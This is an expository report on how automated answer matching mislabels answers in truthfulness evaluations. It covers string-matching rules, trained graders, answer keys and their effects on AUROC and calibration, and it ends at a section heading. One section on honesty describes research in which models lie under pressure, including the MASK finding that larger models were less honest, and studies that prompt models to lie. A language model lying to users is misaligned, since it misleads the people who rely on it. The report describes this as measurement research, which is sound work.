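# Label noise from automated answer matching in truthfulness evaluations

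## From a model's answer to a correctness label

Truthfulness evaluations test whether a language model gives true answers to questions. Related research tests detectors, which are methods meant to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. Both kinds of test need every answer to be labeled correct or incorrect. People could label the answers by looking up the facts, but that is slow and expensive. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found automated grading in 91% of the papers they surveyed. Automated graders make mistakes, collectively called "label noise", which affect every figure that researchers compute from the labels.

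### One question through the pipeline

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), one of the standard sources of test questions, contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks in what genre the American Callan Pinckney's eponymous system became a best-selling book and video franchise. The reference answer is "Fitness". Suppose a model answers "Exercise".

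An answer key is the reference answer or answers that a benchmark stores for a question. TriviaQA's keys often hold more than one string. In a sample of 200 answers, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for such answers the key also includes Wikipedia's alternative names for the same thing. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports that these alias lists have 16 entries per answer on average. For numbers and free phrases, the key holds a single string.

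A grader then compares "Exercise" with the key and assigns the label. The simplest grader, exact match, accepts an answer only if its text is the same as an entry in the key, so it rejects "Exercise" unless the alias list contains that word. Other string-based graders measure how much the wording overlaps, and researchers have to choose the cut-off for a correct answer.

A second language model can also do the grading. In the *OpenHalDet* benchmark (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini receives the question, a list of "Acceptable Truths", sometimes a list of known wrong answers, and the answer to be graded. It returns a one-sentence justification and a verdict of correct, hallucination (a false or fabricated answer) or abstention. Such a grader may well accept "Exercise", so the same answer to the same question can be labelled correct in one study and incorrect in another.

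Evaluators also need to decide how to handle abstentions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with a separate category for abstentions, "not attempted". Li and colleagues drop abstentions before they score any detector. The choice can affect a good deal of data. In a pilot study in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), 37 of 180 test answers were abstentions.

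Meanwhile the detector produces its score, ideally without access to the key. Four families cover most of the field:

- Sequence probability multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each successive token (a word or word fragment) of its answer.
- Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups.
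- Stated confidence is a number that the model itself supplies on request, for instance between 0 and 1.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.

### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration from six answers

The researchers then compute their results from the labels and scores. The table below uses real trivia questions and answer keys, with fictional model answers and confidences. The last column shows what a careful person would decide after looking up the facts.

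| Question, shortened | Key | Model's answer | Confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common name of solid CO2 | Dry ice | Dry ice | 0.95 | correct |
| Genre of Pinckney's franchise | Fitness | Exercise | 0.90 | correct |
| Author of *The Eagle Has Landed* | Jack Higgins | Ken Follett | 0.70 | incorrect |
| Country of the Battle of El Alamein | Egypt | Egypt | 0.60 | correct |
| 1961 film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign | The Guns of Navarone | Where Eagles Dare | 0.40 | incorrect |
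| First name of Madame Bovary | Emma | Charlotte | 0.20 | incorrect |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 3 of 6, or 50%.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the confidences separate correct from incorrect answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If *c* is the confidence and *y* the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), then

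AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0),

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three correct and three incorrect answers make nine pairs. The answers at 0.95 and 0.90 each beat all three incorrect ones. "Egypt", at 0.60, beats the answers at 0.40 and 0.20 but loses to "Ken Follett" at 0.70. That makes 8 wins in 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.89.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every confidence lies between 0.98 and 0.99. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and label, so lower is better. For the six answers it is

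(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.70² + 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20²) / 6 = 0.144.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.7875 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0. The ECE is therefore (4/6) × 0.0375 + (2/6) × 0.30 = 0.125. The Brier score and ECE both need a score that can be read as a probability. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted before it is used in either measure, although AUROC can use it directly.

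Under exact match, with no alias for "Fitness", "Exercise" becomes incorrect and the other labels stay the same. Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. "Dry ice" has higher confidence than all four incorrect answers and "Egypt" has higher confidence than two of them, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. In the Brier sum, the term for "Exercise" grows from 0.10² to 0.90², and the score nearly doubles to 0.277.

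Other single errors give quite different results:

| Labels | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six right | 50% | 0.89 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| "Exercise" marked incorrect | 33% | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.292 |
| "Egypt" marked incorrect | 33% | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.292 |
| "Ken Follett" marked correct | 67% | 1.00 | 0.077 | 0.242 |

The second and third rows each have one correct answer rejected, but one error makes the detector look worse than it is, while the error on "Egypt" makes it look flawless because it removes the only pair the detector got wrong. Rejecting a correct answer with confidence *p* changes the sum of squared errors in the Brier score by *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1. The score therefore worsens more as confidence rises above 0.5, stays the same at 0.5, and spuriously improves below it. In the last row, one false acceptance improves the Brier score but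 worsens the ECE.

With only six answers, each label has a large effect on the result. In a test with thousands of answers, no single label matters much, but a grader that mislabels a tenth of them still makes hundreds of errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) makes the issue explicit by writing AUROC twice, once with the true labels and once with the grader's. Researchers want the first, but they get the second when a program does the grading.

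### Strict and lenient errors

A grader makes a strict error when it marks a correct answer incorrect, as with "Exercise" above, and a lenient error when it marks an incorrect answer correct. For example, if the key is "Jack Higgins", a grader that searches for the key anywhere in the answer would mark "Ken Follett, not Jack Higgins" correct.

| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it incorrect |
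|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | right label; rate 1 − *s* (sensitivity) | strict error; rate *s* |
| **Answer is incorrect** | lenient error; rate *l* | right label; rate 1 − *l* (specificity) |

Each row adds up to 1. The strict error rate *s* is a share of the truly correct answers, and the lenient error rate *l* is a share of the truly incorrect ones. For graders that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, Feng and colleagues use the average of 1 minus the score on correct answers as the strict error, and the average score on incorrect answers as the lenient error.

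Their pilot supplies real numbers for the table. Human annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 and accepted none of the 26, so *s* was 0.42 and *l* was 0. It is tempting to read this as "42% of the rejections were mistakes", but the grader rejected 74 answers in all, and 48 of those, or 65%, were correct. The share of bad rejections depends on how good the model is as well as on the grader. If a fraction π of the answers is truly correct, the share is

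π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *l*)).

With the same grader and a model that gets 95% of its answers right, about 89% of the "incorrect" labels would be wrong. A strong model makes few real errors, so most of the answers a detector is supposed to find would be correct answers that the grader mislabeled.

Throughout this report, "correct" is the positive class, so a strict error is a false negative and a lenient error is a false positive. Li and colleagues instead treat hallucination as the positive class, which swaps false negatives with false positives and sensitivity with specificity. AUROC is unchanged if the score is reversed along with the labels.

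### Matching the key, being true, being honest

So far "correct" has meant true, but an answer-matching grader checks whether an answer agrees with the key, and keys can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that TriviaQA's scoring had marked wrong. In 3 cases the key was wrong, and in 3 more the answer was valid but missing from the key. The answers came from a 2017 system that copied phrases out of documents, which probably limited how many unlisted wordings it could produce.

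Feng and colleagues found a much larger gap in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five question-answering systems, labeled by whether they agree with the reference answers. Their annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks correct were factually incorrect. The annotators sometimes disagreed (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but so large a difference is hard to explain by annotator error. Matching the reference is therefore decent evidence that an answer is true, but failing to match is much weaker evidence that it is false.

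Honesty is a separate matter again, because it compares an answer with what the model believes and not with the world. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the definitions in logical form. A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true. It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith. The Pinckney question shows how the three properties come apart:

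| Model's answer | Model's belief | Matches the key | True | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | fitness | yes | yes | yes |
| Exercise | exercise | no | yes | yes |
| Cookery | cookery | no | no | yes |
| Cookery | fitness | no | no | no |
| Fitness | cookery | yes | yes | no |

The last row is a failed lie, in which the model tries to mislead but happens to give the correct answer. A label from answer matching reflects only the third column, so the two "Cookery" rows get the same label, although the model doesn't know the answer in one and is lying in the other.

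The distinction matters in practice because developers have often presented truthfulness scores as honesty scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticises this habit and tests honesty separately. The test first puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, and records what the model states. It then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent replies count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that measured only accuracy would have shown the improvement but not the decline in honesty.

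A model's beliefs are hard to determine, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the problem that a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard for AI systems partly because it avoids the question of belief.

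Researchers who need honesty labels often build them from correctness labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) prompted models to lie about TriviaQA questions, after using another language model to remove questions with wrong or non-unique answer keys. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence that the model believed it. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer at that step only loses a usable question, but accepting a wrong one credits the model with knowledge it lacks, so a false answer it gives in good faith can enter the data as a lie.

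## String matching and overlap scores

String-matching graders mostly use exact match, containment, token F1 or ROUGE-L. These rules compare an answer's words with those in the key and ignore the question, so they run in seconds and always give the same result. They can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the key, or accept a wrong answer that is worded similarly.

### The four rules

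Most implementations begin with a normalisation step from the scoring script of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose answers are phrases copied from Wikipedia passages. The script puts the answer and the key into lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. "The Guns of Navarone." becomes "guns of navarone". The rules then work as follows:

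- Exact match accepts an answer if its normalised text equals an entry in the key.
- Containment accepts an answer if an entry in the key appears anywhere inside it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used this rule for chatbots, whose answers were too long to equal a key.
- Token F1 counts the words that the answer and the key share, in any order.
- ROUGE-L counts only shared words that come in the same order in both texts, though other words may stand between them. This count is the length of the longest common subsequence.

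Token F1 and ROUGE-L turn their counts into a score in the same way. If the answer has *n* words, the key has *k* words and the count is *m*, then precision is *m*/*n*, recall is *m*/*k*, and the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*n* + *k*).

If the key has several entries, the highest score counts. The program finds the longest common subsequence by filling in a table. Let L(*i*, *j*) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* words of the answer and the first *j* words of the key, with L equal to 0 when *i* or *j* is 0. If word *i* of the answer equals word *j* of the key, L(*i*, *j*) = L(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1. Otherwise, L(*i*, *j*) is the larger of L(*i* − 1, *j*) and L(*i*, *j* − 1). The last cell gives *m*.

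The grader marks an answer correct if its score reaches the chosen cut-off.

### One question, four answers

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the key was "8 September 2010" and the model answered "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." The table adds three invented answers about the video game's release date and applies the same normalisation throughout.

| Answer | Truth | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
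|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2010 | correct | accepts | accepts | 2×3/(3+3) = 1.00 | 2×3/(3+3) = 1.00 |
| Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010. | correct | rejects | rejects | 2×3/(9+3) = 0.50 | 2×2/(9+3) = 0.33 |
| The eighth of September, 2010 | correct | rejects | rejects | 2×2/(4+3) = 0.57 | 2×2/(4+3) = 0.57 |
| 8 September 2011 | incorrect | rejects | rejects | 2×2/(3+3) = 0.67 | 2×2/(3+3) = 0.67 |

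The full sentence contains all three words of the key, but "September" and "8" are in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence has only two words. If the day had come first, containment would have accepted the sentence and ROUGE-L would have risen to 0.50.

The wrong date scores higher than two of the three correct answers, so no cut-off labels all four correctly. A cut-off of 0.7 rejects the wrong date but makes two strict errors. Token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 makes no strict errors but accepts the wrong date. ROUGE-L at 0.5 also accepts the wrong date, and it rejects the full sentence.

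Lowering a cut-off can only add to the accepted answers, so it never creates a strict error or removes a lenient one. Moving from exact match to containment has the same effect. Containment accepts everything that exact match does, plus some answers that mention the key only to deny it. If the program compares characters instead of whole words, the key "Iran" also matches the answer "Tirana".

The same trade-off appears with real answers. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, judged 1,688 answers from the language model Flan-T5 XL to ROPES, a set of reading questions about causes and effects. Exact match rejected 102 answers that the annotators accepted. Token F1 disagreed with the annotators half as often at a cut-off of 0.5 (51 times), but about three times as often at 0.3 (303 times) and about as often at 0.7 (100 times). Most of the errors at 0.3 were probably wrong answers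 accepted, and most of those at 0.7 were probably correct answers rejected.

Wrong answers with high overlap tend to be those where a single word changes the meaning. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the answer "P is not equal to NP" marked against the key "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer makes a different claim, but it shares five of its six words with the key and gets a token F1 above 0.8. Correct answers can also score near zero. In the same paper, "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the key "50–140 cm". Human raters accepted a sizeable share of the answers in every band of F1 above zero, so an answer that scores 0.6 isn't twice as correct as one that scores 0.3.

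### What exact match rejects

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of these failures. Its models are now old, but its classification of the errors is still useful. The study covers answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches. Two annotators judged each answer using a search engine, without knowing which system wrote it or whether it was in the answer key. A third annotator settled disagreements.

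Human judgment raised the systems' measured accuracy by 24 percentage points on average and changed their ranking. The rank correlation between exact match and human judgment was only 0.23. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgment without example questions in its prompt. With 64 examples, it scored 33.9% under exact match and 75.8% under human judgment, the best result of all 12 systems.

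The annotators found 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, and the researchers sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| List question with an incomplete key | 20.6% | the US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
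| Ambiguous question or wrong key | 14% | "K'iche" as the key for Mexico's largest ethnic group |

Looser string rules can fix only some of these errors. In about 10% of the cases, the key appeared inside a longer explanation, so a containment check would match it. Another 9% were alternative names for the same person or thing, which an alias list can supply. But if the key is missing a valid answer, no string comparison will recover it, and the key itself has to be improved.

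Kamalloo and colleagues also tested answer keys written as regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow variations in spelling and wording. On 444 older questions with these keys, accuracy measured by pattern matching was still 9.9 points lower on average than accuracy measured by human judgment.

The strict error rate varied widely between systems. Based on the published accuracies, exact match rejected 22% to 31% of correct answers from the ten systems trained to give short answers. It rejected 55% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt contained examples, and 82% when it did not. The rate in Feng and colleagues' pilot was 42%. A strict error rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another model that writes longer answers.

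Containment reduces this problem but does not solve it. Wang and colleagues compared it with human labels on four chatbots and text-completion models from 2023. On questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, containment understated accuracy by 14 to 17 points. GPT-4, for instance, scored 61.8% instead of 78.8%. On TriviaQA the gap was about 8 points, perhaps because its alias lists are long. Lenient errors were rare on Natural Questions and occurred mostly when an answer negated the key or used it as one part of a different claim.

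Exact match still mislabels answers from much newer models. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which have no answer in the passage. The prompt was optimised for the task, and the models had to return a bare answer in a fixed format. On the 4,990 answerable questions, 888 of Claude's answers and 599 of Gemini's still did not match the key.

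The researchers then had another model, gpt-6-luna, assess these answers. Given the key, it accepted 35.5% of Claude's and 41.2% of Gemini's as equivalent. Given the passage and the question but not the key, it accepted 95.3% and 94.0% as complete and supported by the passage. The implied strict error rate of exact match is about 7% for Claude and 6% for Gemini if answers must be equivalent to the key, and about 18% and 12% if they need only be complete and supported by the passage. No human checked these verdicts, so the true rates are uncertain. But the choice of grader changed which model scored higher. Gemini led under exact match, 86.66 to 85.21, and Claude led once equivalent answers received credit, 92.81 to 91.67.

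Sekharan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 87,000 SQuAD examples. It scored 90.94 under exact match, higher than Claude and Gemini, and matched the key on 94% of the answerable questions, compared with 79% for Claude. Such a small model is unlikely to understand the passages better than they do. It more probably learned how SQuAD's annotators chose their phrases, which raises an exact match score just as knowledge would.

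### Why cut-offs are fragile

Santilli and colleagues collected the cut-offs that researchers had used when testing detectors. For ROUGE-L F1, several papers used 0.5, and two tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. A cut-off used with one score may also be reused with another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, applies 0.3 to ROUGE-L and cites earlier work on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues, but according to Santilli and colleagues, that work applied 0.3 to token F1. The two scores can differ for the same answer, as they did for the full sentence about *Amnesia*.

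Answer length causes most of the trouble. Suppose an answer contains the whole key, in order, along with some other words. Then *m* = *k*, and the score is 2*k*/(*n* + *k*), which falls with every added word even if everything in the answer is true. The answer passes a cut-off *t* only if

*n* ≤ *k*(2/*t* − 1).

| Cut-off | Longest passing answer, one-word key | Longest passing answer, three-word key |
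|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 words | 57 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 17 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 9 words |
| 1.0 | 1 word | 3 words |

*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of a reply that fails for this reason. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The key was "1813" and the reply had 12 words, so it scored 2/13, or 0.15. In the study, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true. This is because, under the formula, a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if it reproduces a key of at least 18 words.

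The effect of a new prompt can therefore be mistaken for a change in what a model knows. In the same study, the model Mistral 7B answered NQ-Open questions first without examples and then with five examples of short answers. The examples mainly made its answers shorter, but its accuracy under ROUGE-L rose from 7.8% to 20.9%. When a language model graded the answers instead, accuracy fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%.

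No single cut-off suits every dataset. Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each for TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The cut-off that agreed best with the annotators differed between the three datasets, and some cut-offs gave nearly every answer the same label. A cut-off borrowed from another paper may therefore not suit a new study's questions, model and prompt.

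ROUGE-L recall, *m*/*k*, avoids the dependence on length because it does not include *n*. With a cut-off of 1.0, an answer passes only if it contains every word of the key in the right order. Santilli and colleagues found that this rule matched human judgments better than the other overlap scores did, but less well than a language model did. Its weakness is that a model can list several candidate answers and pass if one of them is right.

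Length matters even more when a detector also reacts to it, because grading errors then become dependent errors and can distort AUROC.

### ROUGE-L against human labels

*The Illusion of Progress* also compared ROUGE-L with human judgment. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The researchers treated hallucination as the positive class, so precision is the share of rejected answers that were incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect answers that the grader rejected.

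| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The prose beside these results contradicts them, since it credits ROUGE with high precision and a failure to detect many hallucinations. The table and the paper's abstract both give the opposite: low precision and high recall. The table is also consistent with itself. Only one set of whole numbers adds up to 200 answers and reproduces its figures:

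| Human label | ROUGE-L rejects | ROUGE-L accepts | GPT-4o-mini rejects | GPT-4o-mini accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (130) | 100 | 30 | 24 | 106 |
| Incorrect (70) | 67 | 3 | 67 | 3 |

In this sample, ROUGE-L had a strict error rate of 77% and a lenient error rate of 4%. The two graders rejected the same number of wrong answers but different numbers of correct ones.

The researchers chose the sample to include conflicts between the two graders, so these rates do not describe Mistral's answers in general. The main text describes the selection as random but balanced to represent such conflicts, while an appendix describes a set deliberately made up of them. Each grader rejected 67 of the 70 incorrect answers, so the two must have agreed on at least 64, and the sample cannot have consisted only of conflicts.

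The selection affects precision most. In the sample, 65% of the answers were correct, but GPT-4o-mini accepted at most 39% of Mistral's answers to the full dataset. If 39% of the answers were correct and the error rates stayed the same, ROUGE-L's precision would be about 0.66 instead of 0.40.

The high strict error rate is harder to attribute to sample selection. On the full dataset without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of the answers and GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least 80% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted. With five examples in the prompt, the minimum falls to 42%. These comparisons use GPT-4o-mini as the standard.

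### Trained equivalence classifiers

Some graders use a small neural network instead of comparing words directly. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can match, but it still needs a cut-off. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, while Santilli and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best. On the Natural Questions answers, BERTScore agreed with the human labels 68% to 76% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for string matching.

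Other researchers train a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Bulian and colleagues built BEM (BERT matching) on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it to predict human raters' verdicts. The raters saw a question, a passage, the key and a model's answer that did not match the key. They were to count the answer as equivalent if it kept all the important information in the key and added nothing misleading or superfluous. This standard is deliberately one-sided, so an answer that improves on the key passes. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs.

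BEM cut the strict errors in Kamalloo and colleagues' data from 493 to 217, but it added lenient errors, especially on long answers. InstructGPT, prompted without examples, gave 86 incorrect answers. BEM accepted at least 18 of them, all containing claims that the annotators could not support.

BEM did much worse on unfamiliar material. It disagreed with Li, Mondal and colleagues' annotators on 702 of the 1,688 ROPES answers, far more often than exact match did. It accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", pairs of words that are close in meaning but differ in what the question asks about.

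Li, Mondal and colleagues then trained a classifier, CFMatch, on examples based on the rules of trivia competitions. It is a logistic regression that uses the words of the question and both answers, along with the answers' token F1, precision and recall. It takes up less than 1 MB and grades about 10,000 answers in 14 seconds, while a BERT classifier takes 98 minutes without a graphics processor. Its successor, *PEDANTS* (2024), adds scoring rubrics and test data from the trivia community, and its abstract describes the method as more stable than exact match and BERTScore.

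CFMatch still performed poorly on hard cases. The researchers tested it on 371 responses from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, chosen because they were difficult to judge. CFMatch agreed with the experts on 36% of them, exact match on 32% and token F1 on 30%. Since 68% of the responses were correct, a grader that accepted every response would have agreed with the experts more often than any of the three methods.

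## Answer keys and alias lists

An answer key can lack valid answers or contain wrong ones, and even a perfect matching rule will accept the wrong ones. Both problems depend on where the key came from and how old it is.

### Where keys come from

TriviaQA's answers come from quiz websites, where trivia enthusiasts wrote them for human players. For Natural Questions, annotators highlighted the words in a Wikipedia article that answer a query someone typed into Google. One annotator may highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", so the key can hold both, but nobody asked the annotators to list his other names. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) counted an average of 1.74 answers per question in the Natural Questions test set. SQuAD's annotators read a Wikipedia paragraph first and then wrote questions about it.

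OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that the company hired people to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that should not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

### Building and expanding an alias list

Joshi and colleagues took TriviaQA's aliases from Wikipedia. In EVOUNA, which draws partly on TriviaQA, one answer key contains "Moonee Ponds" and "Moonee Ponds, Victoria", and another contains "Cleveland, Ohio" and the misspelling "Clevelnad". Such misspellings probably come from Wikipedia's redirects, which send common typing errors to the right article.

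Si and colleagues built similar lists for other benchmarks by looking up each answer in Freebase, a large public database of people, places and things, and adding every name in its alias field. "Sun Life Stadium", for example, gained "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Land Shark Stadium" and others. They scored the same system's answers with the old and new keys, using Wikipedia's aliases for TriviaQA and Freebase's for the other two. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

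| Test set | Answers with aliases | Names per question | Exact match | Share of rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 → 54.7 | 9.6% |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 → 36.4 | 2.3% |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 → 19.6 | 0.9% |

The source of the aliases matters too. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Freebase aliases raised exact match from 49.3 to 51.8 and Wikipedia aliases raised it to 54.1, mainly because more of the answers are Wikipedia titles.

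Adding names can only raise a score, so Si and colleagues checked 150 answers that the longer lists had changed from incorrect to correct. They judged 145 right, 2 wrong and 2 debatable, and the remaining question was invalid. One debatable answer was "Rufus" for the singer of "Tell Me Something Good". The key was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", but Khan was a member of Rufus.

Alias expansion therefore adds few lenient errors but leaves most strict errors in place. In a 2020 competition on Natural Questions, human raters judged nearly a third of the answers that did not match the key to be definitely or possibly correct. Expansion reversed only 2.3% of the rejections on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the systems were different, but adding aliases probably would not have fixed a large majority of the wrongful rejections.

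### How keys go wrong

The table gives a real example of each main fault.

| Fault | Question, shortened | Key | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing alias | Chief executive of Apple | Timothy Donald Cook | strict: rejects "Tim Cook" |
| Alias too broad | City in France where the torch relay started | Paris, with the alias France | lenient: accepts "France" |
| Stale fact | Largest city in Ohio | Cleveland | strict: rejects "Columbus"; lenient: accepts "Cleveland" |
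| Wrong fact | Was *Star Wars* a book or a movie first? | film | strict: rejects "book"; lenient: accepts "film" |
| Underspecified question | Winner of the last FIFA World Cup | one team | strict: rejects the winner of the other tournament, men's or women's |
| Different level of detail | Where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from | Moonee Ponds | strict: rejects "Melbourne" |

**Missing aliases** are a problem even for graders that compare meanings. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) examined answers that a trained similarity model scored close to zero but human raters considered definitely correct. The largest group involved synonyms and names of people and places.

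**Broad or ambiguous aliases** can come from mistakes in the source. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus collected name variants from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and found that it listed different baseball players from the Tampa Bay Rays' minor-league teams as one person because they shared an article. They dropped every entry with more than three variants. Without such a filter, a grader would accept one player's name for another's.

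Other aliases are valid in general but wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The answer key is "the people's club", and Freebase adds the alias "Everton F.C." This alias would cause few errors under exact match, since few models would answer with the club's own name. Containment would accept any nickname if the reply also mentioned "Everton F.C."

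Si and colleagues have some evidence on this risk. To create training data, they searched for passages that contained an alias but not the original answer, much as containment matching searches a long reply for an alias. Of 50 such examples per dataset, 16 were wrong for SQuAD, 6 for TriviaQA and 1 for Natural Questions. In 10 of the 16 SQuAD cases, the question asked for a particular name of something and the alias was a different name for it. They suspect this happens because the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article often lists the subject's names, which makes for easy questions.

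**Wrong facts** in an answer key reward a model for repeating the benchmark's mistake. The *Star Wars* novel came out in 1976, a year before the film, but the key is wrong, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. A model trained on the questions and answers could learn the wrong keys along with the right ones. On its *SimpleQA Verified* results page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a suspicion that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was contaminated in this way.

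**Underspecified questions** mostly cause strict errors, because the key covers only one reading. A partial key can instead let an incomplete answer pass. Feng and colleagues describe a question that asks for both the source and the end of a river, but its key gives only the end, so an answer that names only the end would match. They audited the keys of 52 questions from their pilot and found 11 that were partly wrong and 3 they could not resolve. Four of the questions were ambiguous.

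**Level of detail** is partly a matter of policy. Wang and colleagues' guidelines for EVOUNA accept "Canada" as the filming location of *The Curse of Oak Island*, unless the question requires something more specific. *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of question answering with retrieved documents, gives its grader the full alias list and tells it to reject broader or narrower answers. "Melbourne" could well pass under the first policy and would fail under the second. Rejecting it is a strict error only if the evaluators decided that a city is precise enough.

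### Why a fixed key ages

Wang and colleagues tried to remove questions whose answers change, such as who the current US president is. They dropped these and questions with unusable keys, removing 590 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA. Their guidelines allowed questions about things that stay the same for decades, like the tallest mountain in the world. Slow changes are easy to miss under this rule. TriviaQA's key for Ohio's largest city was out of date when the dataset appeared in 2017, because Columbus had overtaken Cleveland by the 1990 census.

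Names change as well. Sun Life Stadium became Hard Rock Stadium in 2016, and the new name is missing from the Freebase aliases that Si and colleagues list. Li, Mondal and colleagues offer an optional step that fetches current aliases from Wikipedia's data when the grader runs. This helps when something has been renamed, but updated aliases for Cleveland would still refer only to Cleveland. Their own example is a key from 2016 that gives "Burj Khalifa" as the world's tallest building. Once a taller building opens, that key will need a new answer rather than more aliases.

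Outdated answer keys can also bias comparisons between models. A model trained on recent text is more likely to give the current answer and be marked wrong, while an older model may match the outdated answer.

### Two audits of SimpleQA

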